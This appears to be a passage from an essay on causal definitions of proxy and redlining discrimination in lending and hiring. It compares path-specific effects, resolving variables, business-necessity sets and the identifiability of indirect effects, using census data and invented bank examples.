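Zhang and colleagues first tested the definition on the Adult dataset, an extract from 1994 US census data and a long-used machine learning benchmark. It covers 48,842 people and has 11 attributes. The protected attribute is sex, the "decision" is whether a person has a high income, and the only redlining attribute is marital status. The direct effect is 0.025, meaning that the share of women with high incomes would rise by 2.5 percentage points if sex changed along the direct arrow alone. The indirect effect is 0.175, a rise of 17.5 percentage points if sex changed only along the paths through marital status. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no direct discrimination but significant indirect discrimination against women.

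The second dataset is the Dutch census of 2001, with 60,421 people and 12 attributes. The "decision" is a person's occupation, and marital status is again the redlining attribute. The direct effect is 0.220 and the indirect effect is 0.001, the reverse of the American result.

The Dutch result appears in the 2016 preprint and the journal version, but not in the seven-page 2017 conference paper. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that discrimination "is claimed" when an effect exceeds the threshold; in the published versions, they write that it "exists". The preprint also lists 65,123 records for the Adult data, which is 16,281 too many. The dataset's test file is exactly that size, so they probably counted it twice. The two effects are the same to three decimal places in all three versions.

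### What the 17.5 points depend on

Calling marital status a redlining attribute suggests that someone used it without justification, but no one sets a person's income from a record of their sex and marital status. Income results from many employers' decisions and from people's own choices about work, and census data cannot separate the two. If married women earn less because they work shorter hours, the definition counts the loss as indirect discrimination since the path runs through marital status, even though Zhang and colleagues give working hours as their example of an acceptable explanation for a pay gap.

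The journal version shows how much the choice of R matters. Zhang and colleagues kept the Adult data and the graph and made each of the other attributes between sex and income the redlining attribute in turn. The data then determine only a range for the indirect effect:

| Redlining attribute | Indirect effect, in points | Finding at a 5-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 17.5 | Indirect discrimination |
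| Education | −11.4 to 36.1 | Undetermined |
| Working hours | −2.7 to 7.2 | Undetermined |
| Occupation | −6.9 to 3.9 | None |
| Relationship (position in the household) | −8.6 to 1.5 | None |
| Type of employer | −1.4 to 1.6 | None |

The Adult data are also a weak basis for an arrow from sex to marital status. The dataset's training file lists 13,193 husbands and 1,568 wives. Every legal marriage in the United States in 1994 joined a man and a woman, and although fewer wives than husbands had jobs, that difference was much smaller. Much of the association between sex and marital status must therefore come from how the file was compiled. An effect that runs through this association is weak evidence of what would happen to women's incomes in the population.

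The researchers also reduced every Adult attribute to two values. They attribute this to the computation needed for the graph in the preprint, and to having too few people with each combination of values in the published versions. Merging values can make a direct effect appear where there is none. For example, a bank might ignore race and approve 60% of applicants who earn $60,000 and 90% of those who earn $100,000. An auditor's file records both incomes as "high income". If a third of the Black applicants in this category and two thirds of the white ones earn the larger sum, the approval rates are 70% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants. The auditor would find a direct effect of race, although the difference comes from income. Merging values can also hide an effect.

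A program built the graph using the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of attributes and deletes a link when a statistical test finds the two independent, either overall or among people who are alike in other respects. It then adds arrowheads to as many of the remaining links as the pattern of independence allows. The method assumes faithfulness and no unrecorded common causes.

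To help the program, Zhang and colleagues sorted the Adult attributes into three stages. Sex, age, race and native country come first, education and marital status second, and everything else third. No arrow can run from a later stage to an earlier one. This ordering assumes that a good income doesn't make men more likely to marry, so the 17.5 points may include some influence of income on marriage.

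An unrecorded mediator inflates the direct effect in a similar way. In the Dutch graph, education and marital status are the only attributes that lie between sex and occupation. The 22 points therefore include every other way sex affects careers, such as through the jobs people apply for, along with any discrimination by employers. The sociologist Lincoln Quillian, whom Romei and Ruggieri quote, warned that such leftover differences show how much of a gap the measured factors account for but are a poor measure of discrimination.

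The split between direct and indirect effects also varies across studies. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* found that most of the gap in census data was direct. It measured the gap in a model's predictions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust either split on its own. The census experiments show that the calculation works on real data, but they are not good evidence about discrimination in the United States or the Netherlands.

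### Models that never receive the protected attribute

In a dataset of past human decisions, the arrow from race to the decision has to be estimated, because loan officers may have seen the applicants and nobody knows exactly how they weighed what they saw. When an algorithm makes the decision, the auditor can look up its inputs. If race is not among them, the graph of the algorithm's output has no arrow from race to the decision. Two applicants with the same inputs then have the same chance of approval whatever their race, so P(e+ | c+, q) equals P(e+ | c−, q) for every combination of inputs q, and the direct effect is exactly zero.

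The effect is zero even if the algorithm was trained on directly discriminatory decisions. Suppose a bank's officers approved 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants and paid no attention to zip codes. The direct effect was 20 percentage points, and the zip code path had no effect. The bank then trains a model on these decisions, using zip codes but not race. As before, 60% of Black and 20% of white applicants live in redlined zip codes, and the two groups are the same size.

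Three quarters of the applicants from redlined zip codes are Black, so the officers approved 45% of the people there. In other zip codes, a third of applicants are Black, and the officers approved 53%. A model that reproduces these rates has an approval rate about 8 points lower in redlined zip codes, although the officers did not penalize applicants for their zip code. It approves 48% of Black applicants and 52% of white ones. The direct effect of race has fallen from 20 points to zero, and the zip code path now has an effect of about 3 points.

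Most of the gap disappears in this example because zip code only roughly predicts race. If the model also had surnames, first languages and shopping records, it might predict race almost perfectly. The gap would then return to nearly 20 points, and the direct effect would still be zero.

Estimating the causal graph from an algorithm's decisions, instead of reading it off the inputs, can produce a nonzero direct effect when the true effect is zero. Wu and colleagues tested this on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with age as the protected attribute and housing as the redlining attribute. They ranked the applicants by a simple sum of their attributes, once with age and once without. With age included, the estimated direct effect was 23.1% of the favoured group's average score. Without age, the true direct effect was zero, but the estimate was 2.6%. That is under the 5% threshold,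 so the test still reached the right conclusion. The error is nonetheless a reason for caution about small estimates such as the 2.5 points in the Adult data, although the two scales differ.

For a model without the protected attribute, the test result therefore depends only on the indirect set, and so on the list R. If the auditor of the bank's model leaves zip code off that list, the 3 points count as explainable and the model shows neither direct nor indirect discrimination under the definition, although it learned the penalty from officers who marked people down for being Black.

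## What makes an attribute a redlining attribute

For Zhang and colleagues, an attribute belongs on the list R if its use has no objective justification, but they give no procedure for deciding that. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, treat "redlining attribute" and "proxy" as synonyms and define both by this lack of justification. In their example, an employer considers applicants' hobbies and education. They count education as a legitimate explanation but hobby as a proxy, because the type of hobby usually indicates an applicant's gender.

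The hobby is suspicious because it reveals an applicant's likely sex and has little to do with the job. A garage hiring an apprentice would have a reason to ask about mechanical hobbies, even though the answers would reveal just as much about sex. Other authors distinguish between these two facts and disagree about which one matters.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues define two labels for variables, which the analyst must assign by judgement because the data cannot determine them. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. The analyst can label a variable a proxy if it is a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning that the attribute affects it directly or through other variables. They intend this second label for observable variables, such as a name or the language spoken at home,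 that correlate strongly with the protected attribute and should not affect the decision.

Each label comes with a default for the variables that nobody has labelled:

- On the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. A decision at the end of a path without one exhibits unresolved discrimination.
- On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A decision at the end of a path with one exhibits potential proxy discrimination.

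Suppose an auditor labels income as resolving and zip code as a proxy, and leaves savings unlabelled. The table compares the two viewpoints with Zhang and colleagues' definition when zip code is the only redlining attribute. (No single graph could contain all of these paths, because the arrows between zip code and income would form a loop.)

| Path | Skeptic | Benevolent | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
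| race → loan | Condemned | Allowed | Condemned |
| race → zip code → loan | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
| race → income → loan | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| race → savings → loan | Condemned | Allowed | Allowed |
| race → zip code → income → loan | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned |
| race → income → zip code → loan | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned |

The benevolent viewpoint allows a direct arrow from race to the prediction because no proxy lies on it. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that a predictor receives signs of race, such as a name or a photograph, but not race itself. To catch direct use of race, an auditor therefore has to add a variable like "race as recorded on the form" to the graph and label it a proxy.

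A lender's file may contain hundreds of variables, such as savings, and nobody will examine them all. Under the skeptic default, the lender has to justify each variable, while under the benevolent default, a critic has to find a reason to object to it.

On paths that contain both zip code and income, the skeptic's resolving criterion is more lenient than the proxy criterion. In the earlier example, race → zip code → income → loan, the bank looks only at income. Under the proxy criterion, this path is discriminatory because it passes through zip code. Under the resolving criterion, it is acceptable because it passes through income. There are reasons for both conclusions. A low income makes repayment harder whatever caused it, and the bank never looks at the address, but the bank also passes on a disadvantage that segregation created.

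The resolving criterion is harder to defend when the order is reversed. In race → income → zip code → loan, people with low incomes end up in redlined zip codes, and the bank marks them down for the zip code. The criterion clears this path too, even though the bank may never look at income. Someone can accept income as a ground for refusing a loan without accepting every consequence of income as a ground. The criterion would be more plausible if a resolving variable cleared a path only when the decision-maker relied on that variable.

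Kilbertus and colleagues call proxy discrimination "potential" in the path-based definition because effects along different paths can cancel. Their stricter definition uses an intervention. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Suppose living in a redlined zip code lowers people's credit scores by 30 points, and the bank adds 30 points to the score of anyone who lives there. Setting the zip code to a different value then leaves the final score unchanged. The bank passes the test, even though it uses zip codes and both paths from zip code to the score remain in the causal graph.

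This test measures the effect of zip code on the decision, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of race through zip code. If the loan bank has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, moving everyone from a redlined zip code to another one would raise approvals by 15 points on average. The effect of race through zip code is only 8 points, because only 40% of Black applicants would live elsewhere if they were white. If segregation almost disappeared, so that 41% of Black and 40% of white applicants lived in redlined zip codes, the effect of race through zip code would fall to 0.2 points, but the effect of zip code would still be 15 points. An auditor needs the effect of zip code to assess how the bank treats addresses, and the effect of race through zip code to measure the resulting racial disadvantage.

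### Business-necessity sets

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) require a yes-or-no decision on whether each pathway, rather than each variable, may legitimately carry the influence of the protected attribute. They call the permitted pathways the business-necessity set, after the legal defence that a criterion is needed for a legitimate purpose. Their standard graph has three kinds of pathway: the direct effect, the indirect effect through mediators, and the "spurious" association that arises when the protected attribute and the decision share a common cause.

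The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction through any pathway outside the set. Through a pathway inside the set, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment, and race, acting through income, lowers Black applicants' predicted repayment rate by 8 points but their real rate by only 5. Zhang and colleagues would accept all 8 points as explainable, and Kilbertus and colleagues would accept them once income counts as resolving. Plečko and Bareinboim would object to the extra 3. Their limit is a valuable addition because a lender can exaggerate the effect of a legitimate criterion as easily as it can use an illegitimate one.

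The choice of set also connects two statistical criteria that usually conflict. An empty set leads to demographic parity, where the prediction carries no information about the protected attribute, while a set containing every pathway leads to predictive parity, where people with the same score have the same average actual outcome, regardless of group.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the test to the commercial scores that Northpointe used to predict whether people released on parole in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. They imagine a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but no others. The table shows how many percentage points each pathway adds to the rate for non-white defendants compared with white ones.

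| Pathway | Added to Northpointe's predictions | Added to recorded reoffending | Result under the imagined ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 6.0 | −0.1 | Fails, because it should be zero |
| Criminal record and current charge | 7.7 | 5.1 | Fails, because it should be zero |
| Age and sex | 3.8 | 3.2 | Passes, because the difference is within chance |

If the court had also accepted criminal record and charge as necessary, the predictions would have had to match the 5.1 points in the recorded outcomes. They exceed it by 2.7 points, but the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the excess may be due to chance. The 6-point direct effect doesn't necessarily mean that the software received each defendant's race, because, as with the Dutch census, the direct effect includes any influence missing from the dataset.

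A limit based on real outcomes depends on how accurately those outcomes are recorded. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that data on former prisoners contain convictions, which differ from offences because some offenders escape detection and courts convict some innocent people. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded effect of race includes the effect of that extra policing, and the test allows a score to reproduce it.

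The method also leaves open the hardest decision, which is what attributes belong in the set. Plečko and Bareinboim describe their choice for Broward County as arbitrary and expect social consensus and the law to settle it in practice. They also classify zip code differently from Zhang and colleagues. In their standard graph, zip code is among the confounders, which race does not influence, so a gap that arises through zip code counts as spurious and not as an indirect effect of race.

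### Capacity and use

Tschantz distinguishes an attribute's capacity to serve as a proxy from its use as one. The sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about capacity, which is how accurately one attribute can recreate another. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about use, which requires the attribute to help determine the decision. If a bank keeps its applicants' addresses on file but scores applicants only on income, the addresses could stand in for race, but the bank doesn't use them.

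Some recent definitions rely on capacity alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. Tschantz objects that almost everything correlates with race to some degree, and that the degree depends on the population. A correlation might be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Even a strong correlation does not always make a feature a proxy. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, but a doctor who uses a genetic test to predict the disease is not using the result as a stand-in for race.

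Lenders still need a way to screen their data. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a measure of capacity based on how strongly an attribute's most revealing value points to a group. At the loan bank, 60% of Black and 20% of white applicants live in a redlined zip code, so a redlined address is three times as common among Black applicants. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which learning of a redlined address multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black rather than white. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, sets the threshold on the Bayes factor because a fixed threshold on the probability of membership would treat groups of different sizes unequally. A rule that flags an attribute when some value makes membership 95% likely requires a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

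Looking for an attribute's most revealing value can identify a proxy that an average would hide. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each attribute in the Adult census data reveals about sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position in the household scored highest, but only 0.271, although the values "husband" and "wife" almost always reveal a person's sex. When Zhang and colleagues made this attribute the redlining attribute, they found no indirect discrimination. An attribute can therefore reveal a great deal about sex and still transmit little measurable disadvantage.

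Sharma allows lenders to exempt attributes that reviewers have judged acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what is justified after measuring capacity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains the problem with deleting every suspect attribute, drawing on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's argument that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies, so removing them makes decisions less accurate. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, avoids an absolute threshold by comparing decision tools and preferring the one with the weakest total proxy power.

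Another proposal, from *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), combines capacity and use in a single person's case. It starts from explanations of a decision, such as "she has no savings and rents her home". An explanation counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute. A decision process is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either is such a factor or mentions the protected attribute. A redlined zip code at the loan bank would not meet this strict standard, because a quarter of the applicants from that zip code are white, but a combination of zip code, surname and school might.

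Whether a model "uses" an attribute also depends on what the auditor holds fixed. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that selects programmers mainly by years of experience and gives almost no weight to their university subject. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing an applicant's subject would also change her experience and therefore her score. If the auditor varies only the subject and keeps experience fixed, the model hardly uses the subject. The interventional test of Kilbertus and colleagues lets experience change as well, and under that test the model could be discriminating by subject.

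### A zip code that race does not affect

Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be an effect of the protected attribute. Tschantz objects that a good proxy only has to predict its target. For example, an employer who wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low healthcare costs, so one predicts the other even though neither causes the other.

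Zip codes can work in the same way. Suppose the race of an applicant's parents determines both her own race and the neighbourhood where she grew up and still lives. Her own race has no effect on her zip code, but the zip code still predicts her race just as well. It is a statistical proxy, but not a proxy as Kilbertus and colleagues define the term. The graph contains no causal path from her race through her zip code to the loan, so Zhang and colleagues' indirect effect is zero even if the bank rates the area lower because Black families live there. Plečko and Bareinboim's method would classify the resulting gap as spurious and forbid it unless the business-necessity set allowed it.

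Requiring that the protected attribute cause the redlining attribute is a mistake when the goal is to detect stand-ins. A loan officer who wants to avoid Black applicants can use zip code just as effectively whether the applicants' own race or their parents' race explains where they live. The requirement makes sense only for measuring how much an applicant's own race has affected her chances of getting a loan.

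### Why the attribute predicts

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, count a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. Tschantz calls this capacity-induced use, meaning that the decision-maker or the model uses the attribute because it can stand in for the protected one.

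Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the model is using the group as a proxy for genetic information. Adding race instead would leave membership as predictive as before, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination by race, even though the higher prices may still fall mostly on African Americans.

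Prince and Schwarcz treat redlining as the standard case of intentional proxy discrimination. Lenders and insurers who could no longer openly reject Black customers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods instead, and the refusal was useful to them because it excluded Black customers. In unintentional proxy discrimination, a firm knows only that an attribute predicts something it legitimately cares about, such as future claims. Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning makes this kind almost inevitable when the law forbids the use of a trait whose predictive power no other available data can capture directly. A model without genetic test results would rely on family history, and a model without family history would rely on spending habits, television viewing or location.

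Insurers charge people with poor credit records more for car and home insurance. Low-income and minority customers have lower credit scores on average, so critics accuse insurers of proxy discrimination by race and income. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the accusation is true only if credit records predict claims because they reveal race or income. Prince and Schwarcz consider this plausible but report that much of the evidence suggests credit records instead predict claims because they measure how careful people are. A study of one insurer, which Schwarcz co-wrote, found that credit scores did not act as a proxy for income.

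A practical test for a proxy is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the suspected proxy loses its weight, but this test can mislead. Tschantz describes a case in which two attributes predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method, gives each attribute half the weight when the model includes both, and gives either one the full weight when it is included alone. Each attribute then appears to be a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of the subject can settle which one is the proxy.

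### Four roles for a zip code

The same zip code can predict defaults for different reasons. Suppose a bank lends to equal numbers of Black and white borrowers, and 60% of the Black and 20% of the white borrowers live in a redlined zip code. The default rate is 8% before any of the following influences:

- As a stand-in for race, the zip code has no effect on defaults. Black borrowers default more often by 6 percentage points wherever they live, because employers dismiss them first in a recession and the bank has no data on job security.
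- As a measure of flood risk, the zip code marks an area where floods ruin homes and add 4 points to everyone's default rate.
- As a carrier of past redlining, it marks an area where decades without mortgages left the houses in poor repair. Repair bills add 4 points to everyone's default rate.
- As a mixture, it marks the flooded area in a city where Black borrowers also lose their jobs first.

| Role of the zip code | Defaults in redlined zip code | Defaults elsewhere | Gap | Gap among borrowers of the same race |
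|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for race | 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Flood risk | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Past redlining | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Mixture | 16.5% | 10% | 6.5 points | 4 points |

A model that receives zip codes but not race will learn the gap in the fourth column. When the zip code is only a stand-in for race, the whole gap arises because three quarters of the borrowers in the redlined area are Black, compared with a third elsewhere. Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy discrimination even if nobody at the bank had thought about race.

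Flood risk is an ordinary reason to charge more for a loan, and the zip code would predict defaults equally well in a city with only white residents. But if the bank can look up the flood risk of each house, it has much less justification for using the zip code, which penalizes people who live on a hill in the same area.

The figures for past redlining are identical to those for flood risk, so no statistical test on this file could distinguish them. Neither case meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, because in both the zip code predicts defaults among borrowers of the same race. The cases differ in their history, since lenders helped to cause the disrepair that now makes lending in the redlined areas risky. Whether that makes the path wrongful is a moral question. The historical claim also needs evidence for the particular city, because Hynsjö and Perdoni found that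 the average effect of HOLC's low grades on property values has since disappeared.

In the mixture, 4 of the 6.5 points come from flooding and 2.5 from the link with race. A list of redlining attributes can't show this split, because it either includes zip code or doesn't. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers the whole practice, because it requires only that the usefulness come partly from the link with race. Plečko and Bareinboim's limit works better here because it compares the effect in the predictions with the real effect. Suppose race affects where people live, and the business-necessity set includes the path through zip code. With a 40-point difference in residence, the real effect of race on defaults along this path is 40% of the 4 points from flooding, or 1.6 points. In the model's predictions, it is 40% of 6.5 points, or 2.6. The extra 1 point comes entirely from using zip code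 as a stand-in for race.

### Children and strength on a building site

An attribute can carry the effect of a protected attribute and still be a justified basis for a decision. In Nabi and Shpitser's example of hiring for a construction job, sex may affect the decision through the number of children an applicant has or through a test of physical strength. They treat the path through children as discriminatory and the path through strength as acceptable, since the job requires strength.

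Ranking the two attributes by their capacity to recreate the protected attribute would reverse their order. The number of children predicts an applicant's sex poorly, while the result of a strength test predicts it well. If this capacity determined which attributes were redlining attributes, the employer would have to drop the strength test and could keep asking about children.

The path is acceptable only for this job. An employer who gave the same test to applicants for office work would exclude women for no good reason, although the graph and the test results would look the same. The required level matters even on a building site. If the heaviest regular load weighs 25 kilograms, a test that requires applicants to lift 60 kilograms would exclude many women who could do the work.

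Discrimination can also depend on the number of children without appearing as an indirect effect through that attribute. Suppose half of the male and half of the female applicants have children. The employer hires 50% of men, whether or not they have children, and 50% of women without children, but only 30% of mothers. Overall, 50% of men and 40% of women get the job. The effect of sex through the number of children is zero because men and women have the same family sizes, so the whole 10-point gap appears as a direct effect. The employer counts having children against women but not against men. Testing the direct arrow from sex to hiring would reveal this, but labelling the number of children a redlining attribute would not.

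### Attribute, path or use

Whether an attribute is a redlining attribute depends on the decision it is used for, although the term suggests that the fault lies in the attribute itself. That reading is convenient for lenders, who, Sharma reports, often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Such lists are useful for a first check, but the strength test belongs on the green list for one job and the red list for another.

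Treating redlining as a property of a path is an improvement because it lets an auditor distinguish a bank that uses zip codes from one that uses incomes affected by zip code. But the graph doesn't show why a bank uses zip codes, so the path race → zip code → loan is the same whether the bank is avoiding floods or Black borrowers.

The most defensible view is that whether an attribute is a redlining attribute depends on what it is used for. This view accounts for the strength test, and it explains why flood risk can justify a higher price for a mortgage but not a lower limit on a credit card. Sharma criticizes definitions that depend on what the model predicts, because the same attribute can then be a proxy in one task and not in another. This is a real drawback for a lender checking thousands of variables, but it is to be expected if the justification depends on the task.

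This view can apply to algorithms even though a trained model has no purposes, because the people who choose what the model predicts do have them. Prince and Schwarcz's test can show whether an attribute serves those purposes directly or only by standing in for race. Past redlining is a more serious difficulty for the view. In that case the bank's purpose is legitimate and its prediction is accurate, so anyone who still condemns the practice must appeal to the history of the path rather than to the bank's use of it.

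Tschantz doubts that any single definition of proxy discrimination will work, because a precise one would be either artificially narrow or so broad that it would forbid almost all classification. Judging uses by degree reduces the risk of forbidding too much. In the city with both floods and discriminatory dismissals, the bank could still make some use of zip codes. It could justify 4 points of the difference in predicted defaults by the risk of flooding, but it would have to give up the other 2.5.

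## When the data cannot settle which path was at work

An auditor may not be able to tell how much of a racial gap in a bank's decisions comes from zip codes, even if everyone agrees that the bank may use income but not zip codes. The effect through redlining attributes is not identifiable from the data and the causal graph when a forbidden path and an allowed path branch from the same mediator. A common cause of race and the decision creates a different problem by producing a gap that does not come from any causal path starting at race. Both problems arise even when the graph is correct, and an auditor often can't tell from the data whether it is.

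### A mediator on two paths

Suppose again that income affects both where applicants live and how the bank judges them. If zip code is the only redlining attribute, the path race → income → zip code → loan counts as indirect discrimination, while race → income → loan is acceptable.

As noted earlier, measuring the condemned path on its own means imagining an applicant with two incomes, one that the bank sees and another that determines her zip code. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's name for a variable in this position is a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. In the form Zhang and colleagues use, a variable is a recanting witness for a set of paths if it meets three conditions:

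- A path in the set leads from the protected attribute to the variable.
- A path in the set continues from the variable to the decision.
- Another route from the variable to the decision is not part of any path in the set.

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the effect along the set of paths is identifiable if and only if no variable meets all three conditions. The direct effect always passes this test, because the arrow from race to the decision passes through no other variable. Identifiability also depends on which attributes the auditor lists as redlining attributes. If the auditor added income to the list, every path through income would count as discriminatory, so income would no longer be a recanting witness.

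An invented bank shows how much can remain unknown. Race affects the bank's decisions only through income, and the chance of a high income is 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. Everyone with a low income lives in the redlined zip code, and everyone with a high income lives elsewhere. The bank approves anyone who has a high income or lives outside the redlined zip code. The auditor knows this rule only from the bank's manual, because the files contain no low earner who lives outside that zip code.

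Each applicant has two possible incomes, one as a Black person and one as a white person, each either high or low, so there are four types of applicant. Let s be the share who would have a high income either way. The other three shares follow from s, the 40% and the 60%.

| Income if Black | Income if white | Share of applicants | Decision at the Black baseline | Decision after changing only the zip code path |
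|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | s | Approved | Approved |
| High | Low | 0.4 − s | Approved | Approved |
| Low | High | 0.6 − s | Refused | Approved |
| Low | Low | s | Refused | Refused |

Only the third type gets a different decision, so the effect through zip code is 0.6 − s. No share can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 0.4, and the effect lies between 20 and 60 percentage points. Neither a larger sample nor an experiment that could assign race at random would narrow this range, because nobody's file would contain both incomes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* makes this point about medical trials, which show how some patients fare with a treatment and others without it, but never both for the same patient.

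Further assumptions can narrow the range. If nobody would earn less as a white person, then the second type does not exist, so s is 0.4 and the effect is 20 points. If the two incomes are independent, s is 0.24 and the effect is 36 points. The effect reaches 60 points only if every Black high earner would have had a low income as a white person. That is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the files.

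An auditor may not need the exact value. Every figure from 20 to 60 points is over a 5-point threshold, so this bank fails Zhang and colleagues' test. The test would be inconclusive if half of each group had a high income, because the effect could then be anything from 0 to 50 points, even though the bank approved both groups at the same rate. Shared mediators are also why the Adult census data gave only a range for most choices of redlining attribute.

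Researchers can sometimes avoid a recanting witness by choosing a different path. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this error affects who receives invasive ventilation. In their graph, other measurements made after admission can affect the oxygen variables, and both affect treatment. They change race only along its arrow to the oxygen variables, so each of the other measurements keeps a single value. The oxygen variables would be a recanting witness if they affected the other measurements instead. They found that the error had little effect on how many patients received ventilation but more effect on how long it lasted, and that results differed between two hospital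 databases.

### The dispute over cutting arrows

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for when they can't measure the indirect effect. A recanting witness exists only if some path runs through a redlining attribute, so a cautious data owner may want to remove that path without knowing how much it affects decisions. Their procedure deletes the final arrow of every path from the witness through a redlining attribute to the decision. At the invented bank, it deletes the arrow from zip code to loan. The program then generates new decisions that stay as close as possible to the old ones.

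Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". They argue that if the original graph describes how the bank makes decisions, a calculation on a different graph gives no information about that bank, and a repair based on it can't be expected to produce fair decisions in practice. When the task is predicting reoffending, they would rather admit failure for now and wait for a better method than adopt a correction that preserves discrimination.

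The invented bank supports their objection. Everyone with a good zip code also has a high income, so a rule based on income alone reproduces every past decision. The "repaired" file is identical to the original, with 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants approved, even though the effect through zip code is now zero by construction.

Cutting an arrow is more defensible as an instruction to the bank. If the bank stops using zip codes and their proxies, the path no longer exists, regardless of what applicants would have earned as members of another race. But the procedure can remove too much. Suppose education affects both zip code and the loan, and zip code affects income. Education is then a recanting witness. Because income lies downstream of zip code, the procedure also deletes the arrow from income to the loan, so the bank could no longer use the criterion it can most easily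 justify.

Nabi and Shpitser focus mainly on effects that a hidden common cause makes unidentifiable, and they suggest three alternatives. Researchers can collect data on the hidden cause or a good substitute. They can measure the joint effect of a larger set of paths, chosen so that this effect is identifiable, and use it as an upper limit on the effect of interest. Or they can calculate bounds, although in 2018 these existed only for special cases, such as the direct effect with a discrete mediator.

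The second alternative needs more care than they suggest. They note that the larger effect is an upper limit only under conditions such as all the paths having effects in the same direction. At the invented bank, the two paths from income to the loan meet this condition, and each alone raises approvals by at least 20 points. Yet their joint effect is exactly 20 points, the difference between the groups' approval rates, so it is a lower limit on the effect through zip code. Effects in the same direction don't guarantee an upper limit here because the paths interact, with a good zip code mattering only to applicants with low incomes.

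### Common causes of race and the decision

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute, because it is an inherent characteristic. That assumption fails if, as in an earlier example, the race of an applicant's parents affects both her own race and where she lives. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) treats redlining as this kind of confounding, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* also lists zip code as a confounder. Both divide the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

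The definitions use the same nested counterfactuals as before, and a bar followed by a group means that the average covers only that group. For a change from a' to a, the definitions are:

- Counterfactual direct effect in group g: E[Y(a, M(a')) | g] − E[Y(a') | g]
- Counterfactual indirect effect in group g: E[Y(a', M(a)) | g] − E[Y(a') | g]
- Counterfactual spurious effect: E[Y(a') | a] − E[Y(a') | a']

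The direct and indirect effects are Pearl's natural effects, limited to one group. The spurious effect compares how the two groups would fare if everyone's race were a'. Race is then the same for everyone, so it can't cause any remaining difference.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the raw gap, E[Y | a] − E[Y | a'], always equals

the spurious effect + the indirect effect in group a − the direct effect of the reverse change in group a.

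This is called the causal explanation formula, and it holds even when the variables interact. The direct effect has a minus sign because it runs from a back to a'.

If the data include all the common causes, the three effects can be computed from observed frequencies. Return to the original loan bank, but suppose that parents' race determines where applicants live and their own race does not. Let a' be Black and a white, and let z stand for zip code and i for income. Each effect is a sum over all zip codes and incomes:

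- Spurious: P(approval | a', i, z) × P(i | a', z) × [P(z | a) − P(z | a')]
- Indirect: P(approval | a', i, z) × [P(i | a, z) − P(i | a', z)] × P(z | a)
- Direct, for the reverse change: [P(approval | a', i, z) − P(approval | a, i, z)] × P(i | a, z) × P(z | a)

The spurious effect is 8 points, the indirect effect through income is 8 points, and the reverse direct effect is −7 points, so the gap is 8 + 8 − (−7) = 23 points. Under the old graph, the 8 spurious points counted as indirect discrimination through zip code. Changing the race of every Black applicant would raise their approval rate by 19 points instead of 23, because they would keep their addresses.

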